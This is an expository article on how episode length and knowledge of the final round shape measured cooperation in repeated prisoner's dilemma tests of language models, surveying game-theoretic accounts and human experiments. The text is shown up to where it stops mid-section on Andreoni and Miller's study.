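# How episode length and knowledge of the ending affect measured cooperation in AI agents

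## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ways a test can end

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. Researchers now measure cooperation in AI agents by having a language model, or an agent trained by trial and error, play the game many times against the same partner and counting how often it cooperates.

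Researchers often report that count as a single average, which leaves out when the defections happened. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured nearly the same average for DeepSeek R1 (36.6%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (35.7%). But R1 cooperated at a fairly steady rate through ten-round games, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round ten. The match is only rough, since the averages pool ten different games and the two models faced different opponents. Still, two agents with different dispositions can have the same average. The difference will matter a good deal to anyone who deals with an agent near a deadline, but perhaps not at all to someone whose dealings with it never reach a last round.

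### A single play

The standard payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the first number is the player's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection earns more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. A player who cares only about points can therefore choose to defect without guessing what the partner will do. The partner faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so each earns 1 when both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

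A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the single game, because a player who switched to cooperation would lower their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to defection would raise their payoff from 3 to 5.

Any four payoffs in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), for instance, uses 100, 65, 35 and 10. When the game repeats, it should also meet a second condition, that two players who take turns exploiting each other do not earn more than two who cooperate. With the standard payoffs, turn-taking earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, against 3 for steady cooperation. One variant in Affonso's set of games fails this condition because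 it raises the 5 to a 7, which brings the average for turn-taking to 3.5. Two agents who each cooperate half the time in that variant could earn more than two who always cooperate, so a middling cooperation score does not necessarily mean that they failed to cooperate.

### Repetition and strategies

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for multiple rounds, see each other's past moves and add up their points. Each player earns 30 points from ten rounds of mutual cooperation and 10 points from ten rounds of mutual defection. An episode is one complete repeated game, and the number of rounds in it is the horizon, H.

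A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of the game, including histories that never come about. "Cooperate in round one, then copy the partner's last move" is a strategy, whereas "cooperate in round one" alone is only a move. In a ten-round game, a strategy must specify a move at 349,525 points (one before the first round, four after it, sixteen after the second, and so on), and a single run passes through only ten of them. An experimenter who watches one episode therefore sees very little of the player's strategy.

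Much of the literature uses far simpler rules. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) use five numbers to describe a strategy that depends only on the previous round. The first is the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Five well-known strategies fit this form, with every probability either 1 or 0.

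The strategies "always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore the partner's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but once the partner defects, it defects for the rest of the game. Both are forms of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating when the partner has cooperated and defecting when the partner has not. Win-stay, lose-shift responds to the player's own payoff, repeating its last move after a good result (5 or 3) and switching after a bad one (1 or 0).

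The table below compares the five strategies. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and "after CD" means after a round in which the player cooperated and the partner defected. The last column gives each strategy's moves against a partner who plays C, C, D, D, C, C regardless of what the strategy does.

| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Moves against C C D D C C |
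|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C C C C C C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | C C C D D C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | C C C D D D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C | C C C D C C |

The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. Against this partner, tit-for-tat cooperates in four of six rounds, grim trigger in three and win-stay, lose-shift in five. Against a partner who always cooperates, these three strategies and always cooperate all have a rate of 100%, although they would respond quite differently to a defection. The rate depends on both players, so an experimenter who wants to compare two agents has to give them the same partners. Zheng, Zhou and Wang also compute the rate separately for each round, which preserves information about timing that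 a whole-game average loses.

None of the five strategies uses the round number, so tit-for-tat is the same rule in round ten as in round two. A player who cooperates through round nine and then defects must be following some other rule, such as "play tit-for-tat until the last round, then defect". Following that rule requires knowing or guessing which round is last, so the way a test ends can affect how much cooperation it measures.

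A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points the players would never reach if they kept to their strategies. This requirement rules out threats that a player would do better not to carry out. For example, two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium in a game with no known end and a high chance of another round after each one, because neither can gain by changing strategy at the outset. But if one of them defects once by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and the two take turns earning 5 and 0. A player who let the first defection pass would bring both back to 3 points a round, which is more than the 2.5 that retaliation yields on average, so the pair is not subgame-perfect. Two grim-trigger players in the same game are subgame-perfect, because after a defection each expects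 the other to defect for good, and the best reply to such a partner is to defect.

When both players know which round is last, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. Game theorists show this by backward induction, which means working from the last round to the first and finding the best move at each step. Because the result requires players to know when the game ends, the theoretical prediction for a test depends on how the test ends and what the players know about the ending.

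### Five ways to end a test

An ending consists of the rule the experimenter uses to stop the game and what the players know about that rule. The table lists these separately. All the sentences in the last column come from prompts by Pal and colleagues, though they used the one about "several rounds" to ask for single decisions rather than to run a whole game.

| Ending | How the game stops | What the player knows | Sentence in the prompt |
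|---|---|---|---|
| One round | After a single choice | That no later round exists | "There is no further interaction with the other agent." |
| Known horizon | After H rounds | H, and so which round is the last | "The interaction lasts 10 rounds." |
| Random termination | By chance, after any round | The odds of another round, but not which round is the last | "After each round the interaction ends with probability" 0.1. |
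| Hidden horizon | After H rounds | That the game has several rounds, but not how many | "Your interaction is over several rounds." |
| No planned end | Nobody has set a stopping point | That more rounds will come, with no end in view | "The interaction lasts at least 10 rounds." |

Prompts that announce the number of rounds often repeat it. Affonso's prompts give the total at the start and again in each round ("This is round 1 of 10"), so the model doesn't have to keep count. Other parts of the instructions can matter as much as the ending. *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of whether language models have the same skills in different languages, also uses ten announced rounds and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the player with the higher total wins. Mutual cooperation leaves the totals level, while a lone defection puts the defector five points ahead, so a player who wants only to win has a reason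 to defect in round one that is unrelated to the last round.

When a game ends at random, δ usually denotes the continuation probability, which is the chance that another round follows the current one. The chance of stopping is 1 − δ. With δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, but the players never know that a round is the last. With δ = 0, the game is a single round. Prompts and papers often give the stopping probability instead, which makes it easy to mistake a long game for a short one, or the reverse. For example, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran one tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.25 and the games were very short.

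The kind of test depends on both the stopping rule and what the agent knows about it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares games of exactly 50 rounds with games that have a 0.05 chance of ending after each turn. The agent knows the 50-round horizon only if the prompt gives it, and theory predicts different play when the horizon is hidden. The two kinds of game also differ in length, since a 0.05 chance of stopping gives 20 rounds on average. Zheng, Zhou and Wang avoid this second problem by matching the expected number of rounds in their random-termination games to the number in their fixed ones.

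*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper that misdescribed how its games ended. The earlier version said that each game lasted a random number of rounds, between 7 and 15, and that the players knew the upper limit. Under those rules backward induction could start from round 15, so the paper compared the models' play with the prediction of constant defection. In fact every game ran for exactly 15 rounds, and the prompt showed the current round number but nothing about the end. Because this was a hidden horizon, the prediction did not apply, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison. Cooperation that had looked like a departure from equilibrium could be part of one if the players thought another round was likely enough.

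No experiment can run forever, so tests can only approximate a game with no planned end. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) treats play for an unknown number of rounds as the practical substitute for indefinite play. Pal and colleagues come somewhat closer with the wording "at least 10 rounds", which guarantees another round during rounds one to nine. Their games still stopped after the tenth round, so the wording was open-ended but the horizon was fixed and hidden. A hidden horizon is an imperfect substitute because somebody chose the number of rounds, and a player who suspects this has a reason to guess it. No such number exists for an agent that reorders stock from the same supplier every week under an arrangement that nobody has decided to end.

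## Why a known last round undoes cooperation, and when it does not

### The proof for ten rounds

Suppose two players know they will play exactly ten rounds, and each wants as many points as possible. Backward induction starts with round ten. Neither player can retaliate after it, so it is like a single game, in which defecting earns 1 or 2 points more whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect in round ten, regardless of what happened in the first nine rounds.

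The partner will defect in round ten whatever a player does in round nine, so only the payoff of round nine matters, and defection again earns 1 or 2 points more. A move in round eight cannot influence rounds nine or ten, so both players defect in round eight too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one, which game theorists call unraveling. Each player ends with 10 points instead of 30. The proof works for 2 rounds and for 1,000, so the theory predicts a cooperation rate of zero at every known horizon.

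The steps need different assumptions. In round ten, defection is best whatever the player believes about the partner. In round nine, the argument for defection also assumes that the player expects the partner to defect in round ten even if the player cooperates now. Suppose the player is sure the partner will cooperate in round nine, and thinks that in round ten the partner will copy the player's last move with probability p and otherwise defect. Cooperating in round nine and defecting in round ten earns 3 + 5p + (1 − p), or 4 + 4p, on average. Defecting in both rounds earns 6. Cooperating in round nine therefore earns more whenever p is above one half, so a player who does it may not be making a mistake.

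Each further step back adds a layer of belief.

| Round | What a player must believe for defection to follow |
|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing about the partner |
| 9 | The partner wants points and will act on it |
| 8 | The above, and the partner believes the same of the player |
| 7 | The above, and the partner believes that the player believes it of the partner |
| 1 | A chain of this kind nine beliefs deep |

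The same nesting of beliefs applies to the length of the game, because the partner's defection in round ten depends on the partner knowing that the round is the last. An agent that defects only in round ten therefore reveals little about how it models its partner. Defection from round one comes either from a long chain of beliefs or from something much simpler, such as a habit of defecting.

### Why Nash equilibrium gives the same result

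Nash equilibrium does not support cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though, unlike subgame perfection, it permits threats that a player would not want to carry out. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) give the reason in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*: there can be no last round of cooperation.

If a Nash equilibrium included any cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player might cooperate. After that round, both would always defect and earn 1 a round. A player who might cooperate in that round could instead defect then and in every later round. This would gain the player 1 or 2 points immediately and lose nothing later, because a player who defects earns at least 1 a round whatever the partner does. Since the player could gain by changing strategy, no Nash equilibrium can include cooperation.

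The argument works because mutual defection already gives each player the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the partner can force on them. The partner therefore has no heavier punishment to threaten, credible or not. Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the result extends to correlated equilibria, in which the players coordinate their moves through outside signals.

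A Nash equilibrium can include plans to cooperate in situations the players never reach. For example, two players in a ten-round game might both follow the strategy "always defect, except in round ten if both of us cooperated in the first nine". This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can bring about the exception alone. It is not subgame-perfect, because cooperating in round ten would be a mistake if the exception ever arose. An experimenter who sees only the moves can't distinguish this strategy from unconditional defection, since both produce ten rounds of defection.

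Constant defection is not the best strategy against every partner. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, it earns 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32. The equilibrium prediction concerns two players who are each responding to the other. If an experimenter pairs a language model with a scripted tit-for-tat opponent, and the model identifies that strategy, it can earn the most by cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

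### The dispute over the argument

Many game theorists, including some who proved the conclusion, have found it hard to accept. The economist Reinhard Selten set out the best-known example, the chain-store paradox, in 1978. A chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which earns each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

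In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival, foreseeing this, enters. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that a reputation for fighting is then worthless in the nineteenth town too, because everybody knows the chain will give way in the last. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40. Suppose instead that the chain fights every entrant in the first 17 towns and shares in the last three. It earns 91 if this keeps all 17 rivals out, and 41 even if ten of them enter and face a price war. Selten accepted the logic of the induction but found deterrence more convincing. He suggested that people decide by routine and by imagining what will happen, as well as by formal reasoning.

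Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, from 1981, shows more clearly how a known last turn undoes cooperation. In one version, Alice has a pile of 4 coins and a pile of 1. She can take the larger pile and leave Bob the smaller, which ends the game, or push both piles to Bob, which doubles them. Bob then has the same choice with 8 and 2, Alice with 16 and 4, and Bob with 32 and 8. If Bob pushes on that last turn, the game ends with 64 for Alice and 16 for Bob. Bob would do better to take the 32. Alice would then be left with 8, so she should take 16 on the turn before. Bob should therefore take 8 on his first turn instead of ending up with 4, and Alice should take her 4 coins at the start.

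Now suppose that Alice pushes on her first turn. Bob's reason for taking the 8 coins was that Alice would follow backward induction and take the 16 on her next turn. But if she followed backward induction, Bob would not have had a turn. He has to predict her next move from a move that backward induction rules out.

*The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989), by Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden, disputes the backward induction argument for defecting in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. It assumes that the players begin with a common belief in rationality: each believes the other is rational, believes that the other believes it, and so on. If a player cooperated in round one, the partner would see something that does not fit these beliefs and would have to give up at least one of them. The partner might conclude that the player is following tit-for-tat, and find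 it worthwhile to cooperate for a while. The player cannot rule this out, so cannot prove that cooperating in round one is a mistake. Pettit and Sugden did not claim to show that cooperation is rational, and their objection does not apply to the last round.

In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, play follows the backward-induction path. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The theorem covers games in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move, such as the centipede game, so it does not directly cover the prisoner's dilemma, where players choose simultaneously. It also uses a strict definition of rationality, under which a player never knowingly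 chooses a strategy that earns less than another available one, even at decision points that play will never reach.

The two positions are compatible because Aumann's theorem covers play while common knowledge of rationality holds, whereas Pettit and Sugden ask what a player can expect after a move that would break those shared beliefs. The question doesn't arise in the Nash proof, which assumes that players already respond correctly to each other's strategies. Cooperation in the first round of a game that an AI agent knows will last ten rounds is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning. The agent may have followed the induction but doubted that its partner would.

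### Where a threat can come from

Theorists have found several ways for rational or nearly rational players to cooperate in a game with a known or almost known end. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, explain most of them in the same way. They divide a repeated game into a long main stretch and an end-game, and prove that players can sustain cooperation during the main stretch if the end-game contains a severe enough threat. This requires an end-game with more than one equilibrium, so that the players can go to a good one after cooperation and a bad one after a defection. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known end has only one equilibrium, so it cannot provide such a threat.

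On this account, the lack of a threat against defectors matters more than the existence of a last round. Benoît and Krishna illustrate this with a game that has no fixed last round, where the chance of another round starts near 1 and falls toward one half. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, and defecting on a cooperator 5. Late in the game, the players expect only about one more round, so a defector gains 3 points and risks about 2. Cooperation therefore fails late in the game, and the failure spreads back to the start. If defecting on a cooperator pays 4 instead of 5, the players can sustain cooperation.

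### A partner who might be playing tit-for-tat

Even a small chance that the partner will reciprocate can make cooperation worthwhile when the last round is known. Suppose a player thinks that the partner follows tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. In a ten-round game, the player could cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in round ten regardless. This earns 32 points against tit-for-tat and 9 against a constant defector, while defecting throughout earns 14 and 10. Trying cooperation therefore has the higher expected score if p is above 1/19, or about 5%. In a 100-round game the threshold falls to 1/199, or about 0.5%, because the player still risks only one point but could gain 198 instead of 18.

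*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studied the harder case in which the partner also wants points and knows about the doubt. The players are called Row and Column. Column thinks there is a small chance, p, that Row can only play tit-for-tat, but Row is an ordinary point maximizer who can play any strategy.

If Row ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, both players know from then on that Row is rational, so the usual induction applies and both defect to the end. Row can therefore win at most one payoff of 5 by defecting first, followed by 1 a round. By imitating tit-for-tat, Row keeps Column unsure whether Row is rational. Column can always try cooperating until Row defects, and the value of doing so grows with the number of rounds left, since Row might really be a tit-for-tat player. Kreps and colleagues use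 this to set a lower bound on Column's expected total. Row's total stays close to Column's when Row plays tit-for-tat, so a slightly smaller bound holds for Row. The bound rises with every round that remains, but the reward for defecting first stays the same. Far enough from the end, imitation is worth more, and Row plays tit-for-tat with certainty.

How far from the end is far enough depends on p and on the payoffs, rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. If a is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and b is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, Row imitates tit-for-tat while more than (2a − 4b + 2p)/p rounds remain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a is 2 and b is −0.5, so the threshold is 2 + 6/p rounds. If one also sets aside equilibria that the players could replace with a better one, nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/p rounds remain, which is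 63 rounds when p = 0.1. A game of 1,000 rounds then has at least 937 rounds of mutual cooperation, and a game of 10,000 rounds has at least 9,937.

The limit on the number of rounds with defection does not depend on H, so as games get longer, defection should be confined to a final stretch and the cooperation rate should approach 100%. The theorem guarantees almost nothing about the ten-round games common in tests of language models, because even with p = 1 the formula gives a limit of nine rounds. Kreps and colleagues call their bounds loose. In one of their examples, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although they would expect it only in the last one. Reputation may well support cooperation in a ten-round game, even though this proof does not establish it.

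Cooperation can also arise when Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, as long as Row is unsure whether Column knows. Row then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because both earn more that way. Doubt about the partner's preferences has a weaker effect than doubt about the partner's strategy. If each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, an equilibrium with long cooperation exists, but so does one with defection throughout. If only one of them has this doubt, both defect from the start.

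A more general objection is that the approach can explain too much. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that by choosing the right kind of irrational partner, a theorist can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimax payoff. They saw some merit in this, since one could judge an outcome by how plausible the required irrationality was. Benoît and Krishna removed that defense by supporting all those outcomes with a single type, which they suggest calling senility: a player who is indifferent among all results and who might appear only near the end of the game. Cooperation that collapses near a known end therefore fits the reputation model, but it tests the model only if the experimenter has said beforehand what sort of partner the players have in mind.

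### Players who accept small losses

Roy Radner's 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* relaxed the assumption that players maximize their payoffs exactly. The firms in the model compete for a fixed number of periods and settle for an epsilon-equilibrium, in which no firm can raise its average payoff by more than a small amount, ε, by changing its own strategy.

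If two grim-trigger players cooperate for 100 rounds, each earns 300 points. Either could earn at most 302 by deviating, which means defecting in round 100, when the partner can no longer respond. The gain of 2 points averages 0.02 a round, so players who ignore differences that small can cooperate from beginning to end. Over ten rounds the same gain averages 0.2 a round, which these players would not ignore. In general, if players ignore differences of up to ε a round, full cooperation becomes possible once the number of rounds, H, reaches 2/ε. Unlike the reputation model, this one allows cooperation even in the last round.

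Benoît and Krishna point out that a small average loss per round can add up to a large total. With ε = 0.02 and 10,000 rounds, a player could give up 200 points. One remedy, which they trace to 1988 work by Chou and Geanakoplos, is to limit the total loss instead. A player who tolerates a total loss of 2 points could then cooperate to the end of a game of any length, so H would no longer matter. But near the end, 2 points may be a large part of what is still at stake, since only 5 points are on offer in the last round.

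The prediction also changes if players average the loss over the rounds still to come instead of over the whole game. Cooperating when defection is certain to follow loses a player at least 1 point, which is more than 0.02 a round when fewer than 50 rounds remain. Players who do not randomize would then defect in the last 49 rounds, however long the game is. An experimenter who finds more cooperation in longer games still has to check whether it lasts through the final round, because the two versions of the theory make different predictions about that round.

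### Strategies too simple to count to the end

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), also by Neyman, keeps the assumption that players maximize their payoffs exactly, but limits the strategies they can use. Each player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the partner's move together determine the next state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The machine does not receive the round number, so it can keep count only by moving through its states.

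A machine needs H states to cooperate for H − 1 rounds and then defect in the last one. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it receives the same input every round, so if it returns to an earlier cooperating state, it loops and never defects. It must therefore be in a different state every round.

Suppose two players each choose grim trigger in an H-round game, and both are limited to machines with fewer than H states. The only way to gain against grim trigger is to defect in the last round alone. Defecting in the last two rounds earns 5 + 1, no more than the 3 + 3 from cooperating, and defecting earlier is worse. A machine needs H states to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so neither player can gain by deviating, and cooperation in all H rounds is an equilibrium. With tit-for-tat, the result depends on the payoffs. In a ten-round game with the payoffs above, a five-state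 machine that defects in every fifth round earns 31 points against tit-for-tat, one more than it would by always cooperating.

Neyman's theorem also covers machines large enough to count the rounds. In Neyman's restatement, for any whole number k, there is an equilibrium with average payoffs within 1/k of those from mutual cooperation, provided that H is large enough and both machines' size limits lie between the kth root and the kth power of H. For k = 3 and H = 1,000, the range runs from ten states to a billion, though the theorem does not establish whether 1,000 rounds are enough. Larger machines could use spare states to count to the last round, so the equilibrium strategies have to be complicated enough to use up those states. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games and shows that limiting only one player this way can suffice.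 If the permitted size grows exponentially with H, however, the ordinary equilibria return, with defection in every round.

This theory predicts that cooperation becomes possible between players with a fixed memory limit when the game has too many rounds for them to count. It fits poorly with tests of language models in which the prompt gives each round's number, as Affonso's did, because the model then needs no memory to know when it has reached the last round.

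### An end that is not common knowledge

Both players may know the number of rounds even though it is not common knowledge. An agent that reads "the interaction lasts 10 rounds" in its prompt cannot tell from this alone whether its partner has received the same message, or whether the partner knows that the agent has.

The design of *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) shows how a lack of common knowledge about the last round can support cooperation. One player receives the true number of rounds, R, as a signal, and the other receives R − 5. Neither knows at first which signal they have, so a player with the signal 10 knows only that the game lasts either 10 or 15 rounds.

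Suppose the game lasts ten rounds. The partner received the signal 5, saw the game continue after round five, and now knows that round ten is the last. The player with the signal 10 reaches round ten thinking that five more rounds may follow. If the game is equally likely to end or continue, that player does better to cooperate. Cooperating loses 1 point if the game is over and the partner defects, but if the game goes on, it preserves a partnership that earns 10 points more than mutual defection. The informed partner does better to wait until round ten to defect, earning 3 points and then 5, than to defect in round nine, earning 5 and then 1. Both players cooperate through round nine, and only the informed one defects in round ten. This is a subgame-perfect outcome, although mutual defection from the start is one too.

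The induction cannot start because a player with signal 15 has to allow for 20 rounds, one with signal 20 has to allow for 25, and so on. Milchtaich and Weiss observe that Neyman's results on this question also require some chance, possibly tiny, of an arbitrarily long game. A known maximum would give the induction a place to start.

Cooperation can survive even when players are only slightly uncertain about the game's length. In *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (1999), Neyman assumes that the players always know the length to within a fixed number of rounds. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, each knows that the other does, and so on through ε × H layers of knowledge, where H is the number of rounds. For H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 that is ten layers, while the full induction needs 999. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners'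 Dilemma*, assumes that the players know the length to within a single round. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024), Salmi studies players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive there even when the two deadlines are so strongly correlated that the players are arbitrarily close to having common knowledge.

In Neyman's construction, players can cooperate in a larger share of the rounds as H grows. They can still defect in every round, so an experiment that finds no cooperation would not refute the theorem. A better test would hold H fixed and vary what each player learns about the other's information.

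### A different game at the end

The remaining exceptions change the payoffs in each round. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough finite game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible payoffs above the minimax level. This is a finite version of the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games. The main condition is that, for each player, the single-round game has two equilibria that give that player different payoffs.

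Players can cooperate despite a known last round if each can also boycott the other. Suppose both get −2 if both boycott and −3 if only one does. Mutual defection, which pays 1 each, is still an equilibrium of the single game, but mutual boycott is now one too, because a player whose partner boycotts gets −2 by boycotting and −3 otherwise. In a two-round game, the players can agree to cooperate in round one and defect in round two, but to boycott each other in round two if either defects in round one. A player who defects in round one then gains 2 points in that round and loses 3 in the next. The threat is credible because a player who expects a boycott does best by boycotting too. Over ten rounds, the same plan gives nine rounds of cooperation and one of mutual defection, for 28 points each.

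Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains the general proof in similar terms. The players reserve a fixed number of rounds at the end, in which they reward earlier good behavior with equilibria they like and punish bad behavior with ones they dislike. Before those rounds, the punishments that work in infinitely repeated games also work. The number of reserved rounds does not grow with H, so their effect on the average payoff approaches zero as H increases.

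Smith also found exactly when this works. Not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs at the outset, because a threat against one player can help build a threat against the next. In a three-player example, only one player begins with two equilibrium payoffs. A second player can expect different payoffs in different equilibria once the game has 5 rounds, and the third once it has 19. If no such threat can ever be built against some player, that player gets the single-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, at any length. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so no threat can be built against either player, however long the known horizon. But a test that also lets agents fine their partners or refuse to deal with them may be a different game, and theory may no longer predict constant defection.

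Milchtaich and Weiss let the players' preferences change during the game. After each round in which both cooperate, each player gives less weight to their own payoff and more to the average of the two. Suppose the weight on a player's own payoff starts at 1 and falls by a fifth each time. Defecting on a cooperator earns the player 5 and the pair an average of 2.5. By round nine, the weight on the player's own payoff is about 0.17, so defection is worth about 2.9 to the player, less than the 3 from cooperating. If the game lasts at least nine rounds, the players therefore have no temptation to defect at the end, and the prospect of losing future cooperation deters them from defecting earlier.

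### What each account predicts as the game gets longer

Experimenters can vary the known number of rounds, H, and measure how the cooperation rate and behavior in the last round change. The table gives each account's predictions for the standard prisoner's dilemma, except where the account itself changes the game.

| Account | As H grows | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Full backward induction | Defection in every round at any H | Both defect |
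| Possible tit-for-tat partner | Defecting rounds stay below a fixed limit, so the cooperation rate approaches 100% | A point maximizer defects |
| Tolerance of a small average loss, ε | Full cooperation becomes possible once H reaches 2/ε | Cooperation is possible |
| Limited memory | Full cooperation becomes possible once H exceeds the number of states | Cooperation is possible |
| Length not common knowledge | Cooperation becomes possible in nearly every round | A player who knows it is the last defects |
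| Several equilibria in the single game | Cooperation becomes possible outside a fixed final stretch | The players play an equilibrium of the single game |
| Growing concern for the partner | Full cooperation becomes possible once H is long enough | Both can cooperate |

Most of these accounts show only that cooperation is possible. But the model in which a partner might be playing tit-for-tat limits defection in every sequential equilibrium, meaning that each move is the best one given beliefs that the player updates consistently. Its prediction is therefore the easiest in the table to disprove, though only in games much longer than ten rounds.

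The average cooperation rate cannot distinguish between the accounts, because nearly all of them allow it to rise with H. The round in which players first defect is more informative. If players follow the full induction, they should first defect in round one at every length. If they start defecting with three rounds left regardless of length, they should first defect in round 8 of 10, round 18 of 20 and round 38 of 40. The pattern would be the same if they can follow the induction through only a few layers of belief, so to tell these last two accounts apart, an experimenter would also have to change what the players believe about their partners.

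## What people do as a known end approaches

Many people cooperate at first in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, though how many depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds. Once players have practice, pairs who start by cooperating usually continue until one defects, and then both defect to the end. Economists agree on this pattern but disagree about how much earlier the first defection would come if the same people kept playing.

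### Defection that moves earlier with practice

In Selten and Stoecker's *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), 35 first-year economics and business students each played 25 ten-round games. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs, and mutual defection paid each 10. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 145, and the cooperator lost 50. The students changed partners after every game and wrote down their reasons for each choice.

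Cooperation took time to develop. In the first five games, only 18% of pairs either cooperated throughout or cooperated for at least four rounds and then both defected in every round after the first defection. In the last five games, 96% did. Once players had learned this pattern, they began planning to defect earlier in the game. The average round in which they planned their first defection fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th.

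These are intentions, which cannot always be inferred from the moves. If the partner defects in round seven, nobody sees whether the player would have waited until round nine. This happened in 198 of 621 cases, and Selten and Stoecker filled the gaps using the students' written reasons and expectations. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) caution that the average covers a slightly different set of players in each game, which could explain some of the decline. But intended defection moved earlier in all six groups of students, so the change in players is unlikely to explain all of the decline.

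Selten and Stoecker explained the shift with a simple learning model. A player whose partner defects first will sometimes plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player may also do this after both defect in the same round, but usually less often. A player who defects first will sometimes plan to wait one round longer in the next game, because the partner might have gone on cooperating.

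In a very large population, the outcome depends on how likely players are to shift their planned defection earlier or later. Suppose they shift it one round earlier with probability 0.1 after a simultaneous defection, and one round later with probability 0.4 after defecting first. If they shift it earlier with probability 0.264 after their partner defects first, nearly all of them eventually start defecting in rounds eight to ten. At 0.265, they eventually start in rounds one to three. In a small group, the model implies that cooperation eventually disappears, though this could take a very long time. Selten and Stoecker thought that small errors in the model might overturn this conclusion, and left open whether unraveling would ever reach round one. Three of the students in their experiment never planned to defect first, as a matter of principle.

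### Testing the reputation model

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues by varying the chance of meeting a partner who played tit-for-tat. One group of people played 20 ten-round games, each with a new partner. Two other groups did the same, but with a 50% or a 0.1% chance that the partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. A fourth group played 200 single-round games with changing partners, so nobody could build a reputation.

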